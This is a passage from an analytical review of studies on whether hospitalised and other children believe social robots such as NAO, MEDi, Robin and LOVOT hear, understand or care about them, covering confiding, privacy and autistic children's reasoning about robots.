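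Calderita and colleagues asked 35 children whether the robot could see or hear them, but counted the answers towards a score for emotional attachment. The score also covered whether the child would like a robot at home and would like one to attend them in hospital. The average was 1.72 out of 2, which doesn't show how many children thought that the robot could hear them. A child could also believe that the robot hears without feeling attached to it. The score's internal consistency (Cronbach's alpha) was 0.62, below the 0.7 that the researchers treat as reliable. Children gave low ratings to the idea of a robot attending them in hospital, probably because they would rather have a relative or friend.

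Older children scored higher on this scale, with a correlation of 0.44 between age and score. They may have been keener to own a robot. They may also have spoken more clearly, received better replies and correctly concluded that the robot could hear them. The result therefore may not contradict the interview studies, in which younger children usually credited robots with more.

The 35 children in Calderita and colleagues' study came from a summer school, although the results are presented as evidence about paediatric patients. The children averaged 7.4 years old and played for three or four minutes. What healthy children say about a robot's ability to hear after such a short game is fairly weak evidence of what patients would think when they have to do painful exercises several times a day.

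### What families in rehabilitation wanted from NAO

At the Royal Children's Hospital in Melbourne, the correct answer to a child asking whether the robot understood them changed within about a year, because the robot, NAO, went from being controlled by a person to running sessions on its own. *Adapting a General Purpose Social Robot for Paediatric Rehabilitation through In-situ Design* (Martí Carrillo, Butchart and colleagues, 2017) describes ten months in which researchers took NAO to the clinic every week and controlled it from a laptop. In March 2016 they began sessions without an operator. NAO led exercises for up to 30 minutes, mostly with children who had cerebral palsy and were recovering from surgery, while researchers watched through a one-way mirror.

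NAO served partly as a companion. It opened with some personalised remarks, joined in the exercises and offered encouragement and empathy as the child progressed. A child who felt understood in 2015 could have been understood by the person at the laptop, but in 2016 the child would have been responding to lines somebody had prepared before the session.

The Melbourne team also interviewed five children and their parents after a session with NAO. *Parental involvement in robot-mediated intervention*, a systematic review, reports that both children and parents said the relationship with a therapist was important and that the robot could not replicate it. They also talked about the robot's effect on motivation, and parents thought it could help children to exercise more independently. The other themes were access to therapy and families' familiarity with technology. The themes did not include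 whether NAO seemed to listen.

The preference for a human therapist is still some evidence that families didn't think NAO understood and cared as a physiotherapist does, since a family that did would probably have had less reason to find it an inadequate substitute. But families may have had other reasons for their preference, such as a therapist's ability to support a leg or notice pain. The researchers took a similar view of the robot's role, writing in The Conversation's *Robots can help young patients engage in rehab* that NAO seemed to help most when it worked in a team with a therapist.

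### What staff remember children saying

*Perspectives of Child Life Specialists After Many Years of Working* (Beran, Pearson and colleagues, 2020) is based on interviews with seven child life specialists at Alberta Children's Hospital in Calgary who had used a robot with patients for years. The hospital introduced four MEDi robots in 2014. Staff operate them from a tablet, choosing songs, stories, breathing exercises and fist bumps, and can type a reply for MEDi to speak when a child says something unexpected.

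One specialist recalled programming the robot MEDi while a girl watched. They chose its actions together, so the girl saw where its behaviour came from. The girl still talked to MEDi and was annoyed when it didn't respond right away. The specialist thought children could know that a tablet controlled MEDi and still engage with it as they would with a person.

This is the clearest hospital example of a child who knows how a robot works and still expects it to answer. She may just have been impatient with the specialist for typing slowly. Her expectation was also sensible, because the person holding the tablet could hear her, and MEDi might well have answered if she had waited.

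Other children made remarks that seem to credit MEDi with knowledge or thought. One patient's eyes lit up when it congratulated her by name, and she asked, "How does he know me?" A member of staff had told it her name. Another girl turned to her mother and said, "MEDi thinks I'm brave." She may have believed that MEDi had watched her and formed an opinion, or she may have been using a natural phrase to pass on a compliment, as a child might say that a birthday card "says I'm special".

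Beran and colleagues write that children seemed to trust MEDi implicitly and to believe that its encouragement was sincere. If that is accurate, those children believed MEDi was listening in the fourth sense, caring about what they said or did. But adults inferred this from the children's reactions, and the same adults had helped produce those reactions. They mostly called MEDi "he". When the robot broke down, they sometimes told the child it wasn't feeling well, and used this to talk about how everyone has bad days. A patient who later says MEDi feels ill is repeating what a trusted adult said.

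The specialists also said that people expected MEDi to converse spontaneously and were disappointed when it couldn't. They reported that returning children often asked for songs and games it didn't have, and that its voice could add to the confusion in a noisy treatment room.

The interviews probably give a favourable account of the robot. Tanya Beran had introduced it to the hospital. Jacqueline Pearson had led its adoption by the child life team, was the first of the seven people interviewed, and then helped to interview her six colleagues and analyse what they said. The researchers chose the specialists with the most extensive and recent experience of MEDi, so they were unlikely to include anyone who had tried it and given up. They did ask for bad experiences and brought in an outside researcher to help with the analysis. The interviewees were willing to describe failures, which suggests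 that these steps partly worked. But nobody asked the children, so the interviews can show what some patients said but not how many believed it.

### When the robot speaks for a person

Kabacińska, Teng and Robillard (2025), in *Social Robot Interactions in a Pediatric Hospital Setting*, summarise a hospital trial that compared Huggable, a robotic bear, with a similar-looking character on a screen and an ordinary teddy bear. Children showed the most joy and the least sadness with the robot. They also talked to it more and were more upset when they had to part from it. Kabacińska and colleagues add that children in such studies tended to realise that robots were artificial, but often treated them like pets, as if they had feelings.

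The children may have talked more to the robot bear than to the teddy because they thought it listened better, but having an operator answer them should also make them talk more. Their distress at parting is harder to interpret, because children also cry when an adult takes away a tablet.

Robin's trial at UCLA came closer to holding the listener constant, because a trained person heard the child and chose the replies in both groups. Child life specialists spoke to some patients by video on a tablet and to others through the robot, which they controlled remotely. ISPR's *Improving children's hospital experiences using a social robot* (2021) explains that the pandemic had restricted personal visits. UCLA Health's *A visit from a social robot improves hospitalized children's outlook* gives the changes in mood that children and their parents rated after visits of about an hour.

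| Change in mood | Robin, children's ratings | Robin, parents' ratings | Tablet, children's ratings | Tablet, parents' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive feelings | +29% | No change | −43% | +16% |
| Negative feelings | −33% | −75% | −33% | No change |

Of the parents whose children had met Robin, 90% were "extremely likely" to ask for another visit, compared with 60% in the tablet group. But the mood ratings are hard to reconcile. Children who used the tablet reported a large fall in positive feelings, while their parents reported a rise. The announcement doesn't give the number of participants, and if the group was small, a few children having a bad afternoon could produce changes this large.

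Somebody listened to the children in both groups, so listening alone could not explain any extra benefit from Robin. Children may have enjoyed a robot that moved, or found it easier to play with a cartoon face than with an unfamiliar adult. The specialists may also have behaved differently, since they reported feeling closer to patients and more focused on them when they used Robin. They said that children formed a "trusting friendship", but the results don't show whether the children thought they were befriending the robot or the specialist speaking through it. That may have depended on whether they knew a specialist was speaking.

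### Whether the benefit depends on the belief

An honest explanation could reduce children's relief from fear or pain if a robot calms them only because they think it cares about them, but it should have little effect if the robot works mainly as a distraction.

Distraction alone can have some benefit. Kabacińska and colleagues describe a randomised trial in which children distracted by a pre-programmed NAO robot during flu vaccinations showed less stress and reported less pain than children without the robot. A child can watch a dancing robot instead of a needle without having any view on whether the robot has a mind. The ten hospital staff in Kabacińska and colleagues' own focus groups thought a robot could be useful even if it only repeated instructions and couldn't handle questions or act autonomously.

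Some of the MEDi stories support the same conclusion. One specialist had seen children "completely happy" with a switched-off MEDi, which they pushed around on its cart. Another sometimes introduced MEDi to older patients as a piece of technology and gave them the tablet to control it, which she considered just as therapeutic. The second example is better, because a teenager who makes the robot talk can't easily believe that it is listening to them on its own.

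The switched-off robot is weaker evidence than it seems. Being happy to push a robot down a corridor is different from coping with a needle. A child may also think that a silent robot is asleep, as the children in the storytelling experiment did when an experimenter told them that the Tegas were sleeping. The robot being off therefore doesn't show that the child believes it has no mind.

Other uses of MEDi seem to depend more on what the child believes about it. Praise means more from somebody who saw what you did, so "MEDi thinks I'm brave" may have comforted that girl only because she thought MEDi had noticed. Specialists also said that children gained courage by watching MEDi go through something first. MEDi feels no fear, so the example works best if the child thinks of it as afraid. But children also take courage from characters they know are fictional, so pretending that MEDi is brave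 may work as well as believing it. A child who tells a robot a secret presumably needs to think that the robot is listening.

The vaccination study by Neerincx, Plat and De Graaf (2025), in *Socially assistive robots in child healthcare*, comes closest to measuring belief and benefit in the same children. In April 2024, 225 children aged 8 to 12 met an iPal robot at a vaccination centre in the Netherlands. The robot introduced itself as Chris. It explained belly breathing to some children, and gave others a short pep talk and offered them a hug, holding its arms open for five seconds. Both versions ended with a one-minute video about vaccination and a goodbye.

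An operator sat out of sight about two metres away and started the script from a phone when a child approached, to preserve what the researchers call the "illusion of full autonomy". The robot then followed the script regardless of what the child said or did.

The breathing exercise and the hug did not clearly differ in their effects on fear, but it mattered whether children said afterwards that they had joined in.

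| Average rating (1–5) | Joined in | Only watched |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of the vaccination, before → after | 3.47 → 3.17 | 3.20 → 3.36 |
| Anxiety, before → after | 2.99 → 2.37 | 2.92 → 2.85 |
| Believed that the robot told the truth | 4.25 | 3.87 |

Neerincx and colleagues conclude that such robots are effective because children take part. But the children chose whether to take part, so those who did may already have been more willing to be comforted. They also started with slightly more fear, which left more room for it to fall. A third of the children didn't have a usable answer about whether they had taken part. The study ran dozens of tests, and the p-values for fear, anxiety and trust lie between 0.02 and 0.05. It also had no group without a robot, so the overall fall in anxiety may be mostly relief that the injection was over.

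The researchers suggest that joining in strengthened children's sense that the robot was responsive and caring, but they didn't ask the children about either. Their only question on belief was whether the robot was telling the truth, and a child could say yes because the video about vaccines seemed accurate. Trust may also have come before the hug, since a child who distrusts a robot is unlikely to hug it. Neerincx and colleagues analysed trust and fear separately, so their results don't show whether fear fell most in the children who trusted the robot most.

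*Impact of a Social Robot on Hospitalized Children* (Iwai, Matsumaru and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that put two LOVOT robots in the playroom of a hospital ward in Amagasaki, Japan, for eleven months. LOVOT is soft, has a surface temperature of about 37°C and communicates through touch and movement rather than speech. On a scale where 3 meant no change and 5 meant much better, 110 caregivers rated the change in children's enjoyment of hospital life at 4.47 on average, and in their stress and anxiety at 4.17. Staff gave similar ratings.

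If LOVOT did help this much, it did so without conversation, so children wouldn't have needed to think it understood their words. They may still have felt it was attending to them or fond of them, and some caregivers described children becoming attached to it. LOVOT charged for about 15 minutes of every hour, and children often enjoyed watching it "sleep" during that time.

The size of the improvement is very uncertain. Iwai and colleagues asked adults to judge in retrospect how things had changed, and had no earlier measurements or comparison ward. The researchers estimate that only about 18% of the families who used the playroom replied, and these were probably the ones who liked LOVOT best. Seven of the 32 staff rarely or never had contact with the robot. Children usually become less anxious as they recover and get used to a ward, even without a robot. None of the children answered a questionnaire,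 so the study does not show what they believed.

| Study | Who supplied the evidence | Evidence on belief | Evidence on benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulido and colleagues | 117 schoolchildren and 3 patients | Direct questions about hearing, seeing, feelings and life | Enjoyment, effort and accuracy of poses |
| Beran and colleagues | 7 child life specialists | Children's remarks, as staff recalled them | Cases in which a child cooperated |
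| UCLA Health | Patients, parents and specialists | Staff impressions of friendship | Mood before and after a visit |
| Neerincx and colleagues | 225 children at a vaccination centre | Whether the robot told the truth | Fear and anxiety |
| Iwai and colleagues | 110 caregivers and 32 staff | None from children | Changes that adults thought they saw |

None of these studies tested whether patients who believed more strongly that the robot was listening also benefited more. A correlation wouldn't show that the belief helped, because an outgoing child might both befriend a robot and cope well with needles. To test the belief's effect, researchers could give half of a group of patients explanations like those in the Dutch school study, have the same robot distract all of them during a blood test, and compare the two groups' pain. If the informed children did as well as the others, hospitals would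 have little medical reason to leave the belief uncorrected.

For now, the evidence slightly favours the view that distraction and instruction work even if young patients don't believe the robot is listening. The evidence on comfort and encouragement is too limited to favour either view.

### Why patients may differ from schoolchildren

In these studies, the three boys in Seville are the only patients whom researchers are known to have asked directly whether a robot could hear them. Kabacińska and colleagues surveyed children who had been to hospital, but only 15 of them, most over 15 years old. These children judged a robot from a video and rated it slightly nearer to animate than inanimate (3.36 out of 5). To work out what a six-year-old on a cancer ward believes, we have to start from healthy children and consider what might be different.

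Nearly all of the schoolchildren met a robot only once, when it was new and exciting and had no time to repeat itself, whereas patients in Melbourne could need up to three rehabilitation sessions a day for two or three weeks after surgery. Over several weeks, a child will probably notice if a robot tells the same joke twice or never answers a question, and may come to think that it hears less than it seemed to. But familiarity could equally strengthen the belief that the robot is listening if it remembers names and events. *Social robots in cognitive and speech rehabilitation for children with cerebral palsy*, a scoping review, reports that children formed emotional bonds with NAOTherapist during a ten-day intensive camp, and that children in another study asked a robot, "Are we friends?" Children who ask that are unsure of the answer, and most yes-or-no questionnaires would not reveal their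 uncertainty.

Novelty also affects enjoyment and belief differently. In Amagasaki, adults gave similar ratings for children who stayed more than a week and those who stayed less, so the enjoyment may have lasted. We can't tell from these ratings whether the children who stayed longer had changed their minds about what LOVOT was.

Illness affects how a child and a robot interact. A child with weak arms gets more corrections from NAOTherapist than a healthy child, and a child with slurred speech gets fewer sensible replies from any robot that relies on speech recognition. The same robot may therefore seem attentive to one child and uninterested to another, as the storytelling robot ELLA did to Andrew. Pain and tiredness may also leave a child with less energy to test what a robot can do, so a mistaken belief about it could last longer.

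According to the three-factor account, fear and loneliness could strengthen a child's belief in a robot, whereas repeated failures could weaken it. UMass Memorial Health's *Helping Children Heal, Robin the Robot Enhances Care for Pediatric Patients* says that Robin most often visits children who have been in hospital for some time or are in isolation because of an infection or immune disorder. If the account is right, these are the patients most likely to think that the robot cares. No study has tested this prediction in patients. Fear can also keep a child away from a robot, and the MEDi specialists were more cautious with children aged three or under, who might find it frightening and have trouble separating fantasy from reality.

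Parents can correct a child's belief about the robot or encourage it. At the Dutch vaccination centre, each child met the robot with a parent or guardian standing beside or behind them. Parents may also affect whether the robot helps. Kabacińska and colleagues describe a study in which 18 young patients interacted with Paro, a robotic seal, either alone or with a parent, and stress and anxiety fell only when a parent was there.

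With so few children, that result could easily be due to chance. But children who were alone did not gain the most, as they should have if robots helped mainly by standing in for a missing companion. Parents who were present may have joined in the game, or relaxed and so helped their child relax. In Kabacińska and colleagues' survey, only 20% of parents wanted to take part when their child played with a robot.

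## Children who confide in robots

Few researchers have asked patients whether a robot is listening, but several have studied what other children tell robots. A child may tell a robot about a bully without believing that it is listening. People also confide in dogs and diaries, and children report feeling miserable on paper forms without thinking that the paper can hear them. Confiding in a robot may therefore be no better evidence of belief than a yes on a questionnaire, even though a secret can get out and embarrass the child who told it.

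A child could confide in a robot for at least three reasons. They may think it understands them. They may think it won't judge them, either because it seems kind or because they believe machines don't have opinions. Or they may think nobody will hear, as if they were writing in a diary, in which case confiding in the robot is evidence that they don't believe it is listening. To tell these reasons apart, researchers need to compare what children tell a robot with what they tell a person or write on a form, and ask them afterwards what they thought of the listener.

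### Secrets and bullying

In an early experiment by Cindy Bethel of Mississippi State University and her colleagues, children aged about four to six played follow-the-leader with an adult and with a humanoid robot. The lead investigator told each child a secret they were not supposed to share. During a break in the game, the child was asked five questions designed to draw it out. Children were about as likely to tell the robot as the adult, with a similar amount of prompting, but the results were inconclusive and did not rule out a real difference. The secret also wasn't the child's own, so they had little to lose by sharing it. Some four-year-olds may also answer whoever asks.

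Bullying is a better test, because children often have reasons to keep quiet about it. *Using Robots to Interview Children about Bullying* (Bethel and May, 2016) compared the answers of 60 children aged 8 to 12, half interviewed by a robot and half by a person. The two groups' answers differed little. Children were more likely to tell the robot that pupils at their school got teased about their looks, but one difference among many questions could easily be due to chance. Only nine children said that anyone had bullied them in the past month, so the study could hardly have shown whether victims prefer to tell a robot.

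Bethel's group then ran two more studies, which Henkel, Baugus and colleagues (2019) describe in *User expectations of privacy in robot assisted therapy*. The studies produced 142 usable interviews with children aged 8 to 17. Robots conducted 75 of them and people conducted 67. Each interview lasted about half an hour and followed the methods investigators use with child witnesses. The interviewer asked about the child's hobbies and family, and then about insults, gossip, exclusion and violence at school.

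Two researchers in another room ran every interview. One chose the interviewer's next line, and the other typed in details the child had mentioned so that later questions could refer to them. The interviewer was either a robot, which spoke the line aloud, or a person, who read it from a screen behind the child's chair. The robots and the people said much the same things, which makes the comparison unusually fair. The setup also made the people more like robots, since they kept their faces neutral and reacted little to what they heard. The human interviewers' results might have been better with a warmer adult and worse with a disapproving one.

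Afterwards, another researcher asked the children what they thought of the interviewer. The last two rows below show how many children gave these reasons without being asked about them directly.

| What children said about the interviewer | Robot | Person |
|---|---|---|
| It understood what I said | 89% | 85% |
| It understood how I felt | 63% | 85% |
| It could give me helpful advice | 85% | 98% |
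| It liked me | 60% | 61% |
| I could tell it things I couldn't tell other people | 55% | 38% |
| It would keep what I said private | 19% | 7% |
| It wouldn't judge me | 11% | 3% |

This is one of the few studies to ask separately about words and feelings. The children thought the robots understood words about as well as people did, but feelings less well. One child concluded that the robot interviewer was listening because it asked about specific things the child had said. This was sensible reasoning, but it was the researcher, typing in the next room, who was listening.

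The figures for caring are less clear. About 60% of children in each group thought the interviewer liked them. In the published table, 21 of 73 children said the robot did *not* like them, compared with 1 of 66 for the human interviewers. But the table's p-value of 0.06 fits only if the robot's "no" and "unsure" figures were swapped, in which case eight children said the robot did not like them.

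More children said they could tell the robot things they couldn't tell others, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.09; 95% confidence interval from no difference to about 33 percentage points). Mother Jones' *Kids Are Especially Tough to Interview About Abuse. Are Robots the Solution?* (2020) reports that in one of Bethel's experiments, more than half of the children said they could confide in the robot in a way they couldn't with a human. That result is less impressive given that 38% said much the same about a person reading lines from a screen. Henkel and colleagues had not yet analysed what the children disclosed, so their results show whom children felt able to confide in, but not whether they disclosed more to one than the other.

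### The Cambridge wellbeing studies

In 2022, the University of Cambridge announced that robots can be better at detecting problems with children's mental wellbeing than questionnaires filled in by the children or their parents. In the study behind this claim, 28 children aged 8 to 13 and their parents first completed questionnaires online. Each child then spent 45 minutes alone with a NAO robot while researchers and a parent or guardian watched from the next room.

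NAO asked each child about a happy and a sad memory from the past week. It then read out a short questionnaire about mood, asked what was happening in some pictures, and read out a longer questionnaire about anxiety, panic and low mood. The researchers sorted the children into three groups using the short questionnaire. Children with the fewest signs of mood problems gave more positive answers to the robot than they had online, while those with the most gave more negative ones. Some children told the robot things they had not shared before. Nida Itrat Abbasi, who led the study, suggested that children might see NAO as a confidante because they feel they "won't get into trouble" for sharing secrets with it.

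The team later repeated the experiment over Zoom and Skype, holding three sessions, at least a week apart, with each of 40 children in several countries (Abbasi, Laban and colleagues, 2024, *A Longitudinal Study of Child Wellbeing Assessment via Online Interactions*). In the first session, the 14 children with the most signs of trouble had a median score of 26 out of 75 on the longer questionnaire when NAO asked the questions, compared with 9 from their own earlier answers online and 8.5 from their parents' answers.

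Some of the rise from 9 to 26 would appear even if children were exactly as candid with a form as with a robot, because Abbasi and colleagues formed the groups from answers that the children gave to the robot earlier in the same session. A child who was having a bad day, or who tended to choose stronger answers when talking to NAO, was more likely to be placed in the troubled group and then to answer the longer questionnaire in the same way. The children gave their online answers on a different day. The 2022 study sorted children in the same way and has the same problem.

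The averages for all 40 children avoid this problem and differ much less. The mean score was 12.6 across the robot sessions, 11.2 when children answered for themselves online and 9.1 when parents answered for them. The troubled group's median also fell to 18.5 in the second session. Abbasi and colleagues suggest that unusually high scores may have moved back towards normal, or the children may have felt better. A fairer test would randomly assign children to answer the same questions on the same day, either to NAO or on paper. Without such a test, the Cambridge results are weak evidence that children disclose more to a robot than on a form.

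The studies do show that children will answer a robot's questions about feeling worthless or thinking about death. But these children had little privacy. In the online study, the researchers told them they were being recorded, asked parents to stay within earshot, and decided when the NAO robot should move on to its next line. NAO's lines were fixed in advance, so it could not adapt its questions to what a child had just revealed.

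### Nervous children and the robot as confidant

The Cambridge team later extended the original laboratory study to 41 children. In *Humanoid Robots for Wellbeing Assessment in Children*, Abbasi, Spitale and colleagues analysed the 37 who had answered questions about NAO after their session. Nine statements measured how well the robot served as a confidant, including "The robot was listening carefully", "The robot cared about what I was saying" and "The robot understood what I was saying". Others covered whether talking to it was comforting or like talking to a friend. Scores could range from 9 to 45.

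Children who were less anxious about the robot gave it a median score of 33 on the confidant scale, and more anxious children gave it 30 (p = 0.047). Nervous children may find it harder to see a robot as a good listener, but the difference could also come from how anxiety was measured. The anxiety questionnaire asked, among other things, how anxious children felt about whether the robot understood them and could follow their stories. A child who doubted that NAO understood could score high on anxiety and low on the confidant scale for that reason alone. Abbasi and colleagues also point out that they asked all of these questions after the session, so children's opinion of NAO could have caused their anxiety instead of resulting from it.

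Most of the children were not very anxious either. The 89.2% reported to feel some anxiety includes every child who scored above the lowest possible total. The median score was 21 on a scale from 11 to 66, close to what a child would score by answering "I hardly feel any anxiety" to every question.

The children's behaviour fits the questionnaire results, though the numbers are small. When NAO asked about their day, it waited about two seconds and then said "uhuh" to encourage a reply. Roughly 4 of the 20 less anxious children waited for this prompt before answering, compared with 7 of the 17 more anxious ones. Most children in both groups went on to give some details. One told NAO they were really sad because their father had left to work in California. NAO's scripted reply could not address this news, so it could not show the child whether NAO had understood.

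In the online study, children with more symptoms rated NAO higher as a confidant than those with the fewest, with medians of 37 and 33. We would expect this from the three-factor account if troubled children are lonelier, and it would matter in hospitals. But the difference appeared only when Abbasi and colleagues combined the three sessions, which counted each child three times. The troubled children were also more anxious about the robot.

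### Who the children thought was listening

Believing that a robot understands could explain why a child talks to it at all. That belief can't explain why a child would tell a robot more than they would tell a person, because children in the bullying studies thought people understood their words about as well as robots did, and their feelings better. If children do confide more in robots, the reason must be something they think robots lack, such as disapproval, a reason to gossip or the power to punish.

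Some children said this themselves. One expected to feel better talking to the robot because telling a person was "basically just like a guilt trip". Only 11% mentioned judgment, but nobody had asked them about it, so more may have had it in mind. Children who met a robot had more chances to bring up privacy and judgment because they answered two extra questions, including how the robot differed from a human. The robots still did better on both when Henkel and colleagues excluded those answers.

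The third reading, that nobody will hear, could mean that the child thinks nothing is listening, not even the robot. The bullying studies offer little support for this, because 89% of the children thought the robot had understood what they said. *Physical extracurricular activities in educational child-robot interaction* (2016) compared two groups of children, and 58% of one and 55% of the other said they would tell the robot a secret. A few children in that study do seem to have thought that nothing was listening, since three of those asked said the robot could neither see nor hear. A child who thinks a robot is deaf but still tells it a secret is using it like a diary, and researchers should not count this as believing that the robot listens.

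Alternatively, a child may think the robot hears but no *person* does. This fits the children who said the robot would keep their words private. Several of them reasoned that it would gain nothing by telling anyone, which makes sense only if they believed it had heard the secret and could pass it on. Older children gave such reasons most often. In the study of 12- to 17-year-olds, privacy or judgment came up in 44% of the robot interviews and 15% of the human ones, compared with 18% and 9% in the younger group. Teenagers may worry more about privacy, or just be better at explaining themselves.

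The evidence best fits the view that these children think the robot understands what they say and that telling it will have few consequences for them. They may or may not also think it cares. This conclusion is tentative because the researchers asked children about the robot only after the interview, when a child who has just told it something private has a motive to decide that it can be trusted. An experimenter could test the conclusion by telling some children beforehand that the robot doesn't understand words, and others that a member of staff will hear everything. If only the second warning made children hold back, they had been relying on no person hearing them, not on the robot understanding them.

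One child in the bullying studies seems to have given themselves that second warning. The child said that it felt good to talk, but "I had to stop myself because it's a robot", and they didn't know where their words were going.

### Words that travel further than the child expects

That child had good reason to be careful, because the interview room contained three cameras and three microphones. The researchers had told every child and parent about the recording and obtained signed consent, yet about a fifth of the children who met a robot said that it would protect their privacy. They may have forgotten about the recording, or they may have been thinking of classmates and teachers, who would not find out what they said. Signed consent evidently doesn't ensure that a child connects the friendly robot with the people in the next room.

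Henkel and colleagues also asked 16 university students about Therabot, a robotic dog they are designing for therapy. Fourteen would accept recording under certain conditions, such as consent, or recording only what was useful for treatment. A seven-year-old in hospital is unlikely to set such conditions. *The Robot Who Knew Too Much* notes that people are often unaware that devices collect personal information and use it later, and that researchers know little about how this affects children. A robot that hid from a child that it was recording would be an example of what the philosopher John Danaher calls hidden state deception, in which a robot conceals a capacity it has.

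Young patients may also expect different things of a robot than children visiting a laboratory do. A child on a ward may see the robot as part of the care team and assume that whatever they tell it will reach the nurses. The greater danger for that child is that nobody finds out what they told the robot.

### Words that reach nobody

Suppose a girl on a ward tells a robot that a relative hits her. If a person is operating the robot, that person hears her and can get help. If the robot is following a script, it may say "thank you for telling me" and start a joke. If it runs on a language model, it may give a kind and relevant answer, and leave a transcript that no one reads for days. She can't easily tell which of these is happening. The better the reply, the more reason she has to think she has told someone, and she may not want to repeat something that was so hard to say.

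Software could look for such remarks and alert staff, but it would depend on speech recognition, which works worst for very young children and those with speech difficulties. It could also miss an indirect report, such as a child saying only that she doesn't want to go home.

This risk was much lower in the studies described here because people were paying attention. In Mississippi, a researcher watched each interview, interrupted if the child became upset, and gave the parent a list of psychological services. In Cambridge, the team and a parent were next door. If a hospital used the same robot without those people, nobody who could act on what a child said would hear it.

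Dogan, Geijer-Simpson and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Social Robots for Inclusive Child Wellbeing Assessment*, held focus groups about using robots to assess children with language disorders or a background of forced migration. The participants were two parents and twelve professionals, including counsellors, nurses and psychologists. They thought a robot could make shameful subjects easier to talk about. But one said the assessment was meant to help another person understand the child and arrange help, and that "the intention is not that you should share your secrets with someone." Another warned that asking children how they feel could bring out reports of harm, and wanted someone in the room who could follow them up.

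None of these researchers asked the children who else knew what they had told the robot. That question could show whether a child who described a bully realised that two researchers had heard every word. It could also identify children who believed the doctors knew, when the robot was working alone, and who may be waiting for help that no one knows they need.

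## Autistic children in robot-assisted therapy

Most of the children in the studies so far were not autistic. Yet researchers and therapists have used robots with autistic children for more than twenty years, usually to help them practise social skills such as taking turns or recognising emotions.

The usual argument for using a robot is that it is more predictable than a person. A therapist who praises a child repeatedly varies in tone, expression and wording, and an autistic child may struggle to tell which changes mean something. A robot can say "well done" the same way every time. *Sally and… Cozmo?*, a pilot study with a toy robot, describes robots' cues as simplified, consistent and contingent. Amirova, Rakhymbayeva and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of Parental Involvement in Robot-Assisted Autism Therapy*, give an example from a rehabilitation centre in Kazakhstan. A NAO robot pointed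 to a photograph of a situation, such as waiting at a bus stop, and acted out the emotion. It said that it felt bored waiting for the bus and pointed to a photograph of a bored boy, so the child had only one feeling and one cause to deal with.

Robot-assisted therapy may help autistic children. *Robot-Assisted Autism Therapy (RAAT)* (Szymona, Maciejewski and colleagues, 2021) describes a trial in which 14 autistic children had group therapy with or without the robot NAO. Afterwards, all the children in the robot group could recognise shame, and none of the others could. However, a child can learn to recognise shame without believing that NAO feels it.

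Some autistic children find a robot distressing at first. McGregor, von dem Hagen and colleagues (2025), in *Supporting Autistic Children's Participation in Research Studies*, cite a study in which introducing the robot gradually reduced the withdrawal rate among autistic children from 87.5% to 10.5%. Language models could weaken the argument that robots suit autistic children because they are predictable, since these models often word the same answer differently. A robot that converses better may therefore be less suitable for a child who likes repetition.

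Findings from other children may not apply to autistic children. Those findings depend on children reading a robot's gaze and timing, working out what it knows, and then discussing it with a stranger. Autistic children often find all of this harder with people, so they might be less likely to think a nodding robot is listening. But they might be more likely to think so if a robot's few simple signals are easier to follow than a person's.

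### Where the robot will look for its ball

In *Theory of Robot Mind*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019) tested whether children can work out that a robot believes something false. They compared 20 autistic children in China, aged 5 to 8, with 20 non-autistic children aged 5 to 7. The groups had similar average ages (6.8 and 6.4) and IQs (105 and 107).

Suppose a girl takes the first test. NAO, which the researchers called Naonao, shows her a ball, says that it will put the ball in a box and come back for it later, and leaves the room. The experimenter then gets her to hide the ball in a bag and asks three questions:

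1. Where is the ball now? (In the bag.)
2. Where was it before Naonao left? (In the box.)
3. Where will Naonao look for it first? (In the box.)

The first two questions check that the child followed what happened, and every child in the study got them right. For the third, she has to set aside what she knows and predict from what Naonao last saw. If she says "the bag", she has used her own knowledge.

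In the second test, the experimenter showed the child the sweets in a sweet box, swapped them for crayons, and asked what Naonao, who had never seen the box, would say was in it. The correct answer is sweets.

| Result on the third question | Autistic children | Non-autistic children |
|---|---|---|
| Right in both tests | 4 | 11 |
| Right in one | 7 | 7 |
| Wrong in both | 9 | 2 |
| Average share correct | 38% | 73% |

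The difference between the groups is fairly clear (p = 0.009). Zhang and colleagues say in their discussion that the autistic children did worse than chance, but their analysis found no significant difference from the 50% expected from guessing.

The researchers conclude that autistic children are less likely to attribute mental states to a robot, but the results don't quite show this. A child who expects the robot, Naonao, to look in the bag has credited it with knowledge it couldn't have, which is not the same as denying that it knows anything. Nor does a correct answer prove that a child thinks the robot has a mind, since children also pass such tests with toy figures.

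Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not run the same tests with a person in the robot's place. In earlier research they cite, autistic children had an even chance of passing both standard tests only when their language reached the level of a typical nine-year-old. Most of the autistic children in the study were younger than nine and had average IQs, so they might have done just as badly with a person.

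The wording may also have confused some children. Baratgin, Dubois-Sage and colleagues (2020), in *Pragmatics in the False-Belief Task*, argue that children under four fail a classic version of the task partly because an adult's question is ambiguous. A child could hear "Where will Naonao look?" as a request to help Naonao find the ball.

If the difficulty is real, it could affect how a child talks to a robot in therapy. A boy who assumes that NAO already knows about his bad morning has no reason to mention it. His therapist might wrongly conclude from his silence that he doesn't think the robot can listen.

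Zhang and colleagues also showed the children four cards and asked whether Naonao was most like a toy, a machine, a human or an animal. Half of the autistic children chose toys, 20% machines, 20% humans and 10% animals. The other children chose toys and machines equally often (40% each), but the difference between the groups could easily be due to chance. The children's choices did not predict how well they did in the false-belief tests.

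### Learning not to trust a robot

Zhang's group also tested how quickly children stop trusting a robot that misleads them, in *Could social robots facilitate children with autism spectrum disorders in learning distrust and deception?* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2019). These were almost certainly the same 40 children as in the false-belief paper, because the ages and IQ scores in the two papers match to the second decimal place.

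An experimenter hid tokens under two of three cups but told the child that only one cup had a token. Naonao pretended to check the cups, pointed to the empty one and said, "The token is here." If the child chose another cup, they won a token, which counted towards a prize. They played ten rounds, and Naonao was wrong every time. A child passed by ignoring its advice five times in a row. In a second game, the child hid the token and could win by pointing Naonao to the wrong cup.

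All the non-autistic children and 70% of the autistic children passed the first game. A child who picked cups at random would have had about a 35% chance of passing, which means many of the autistic children had learned to distrust the robot. In the second game, 90% of the non-autistic children and 55% of the autistic children learned to deceive it.

Afterwards, the experimenter asked eight yes-or-no questions.

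| Percentage who said yes | Autistic children | Non-autistic children |
|---|---|---|
| Is Naonao alive? | 55 | 35 |
| Does it eat? | 25 | 10 |
| Does it sleep? | 50 | 35 |
| Will it grow up? | 40 | 10 |
| Does it have parents? | 75 | 75 |
| Would it feel pain if you beat it? | 65 | 35 |
| Would it feel happy if you gave it gifts? | 35 | 15 |
| Do you like it? | 90 | 95 |

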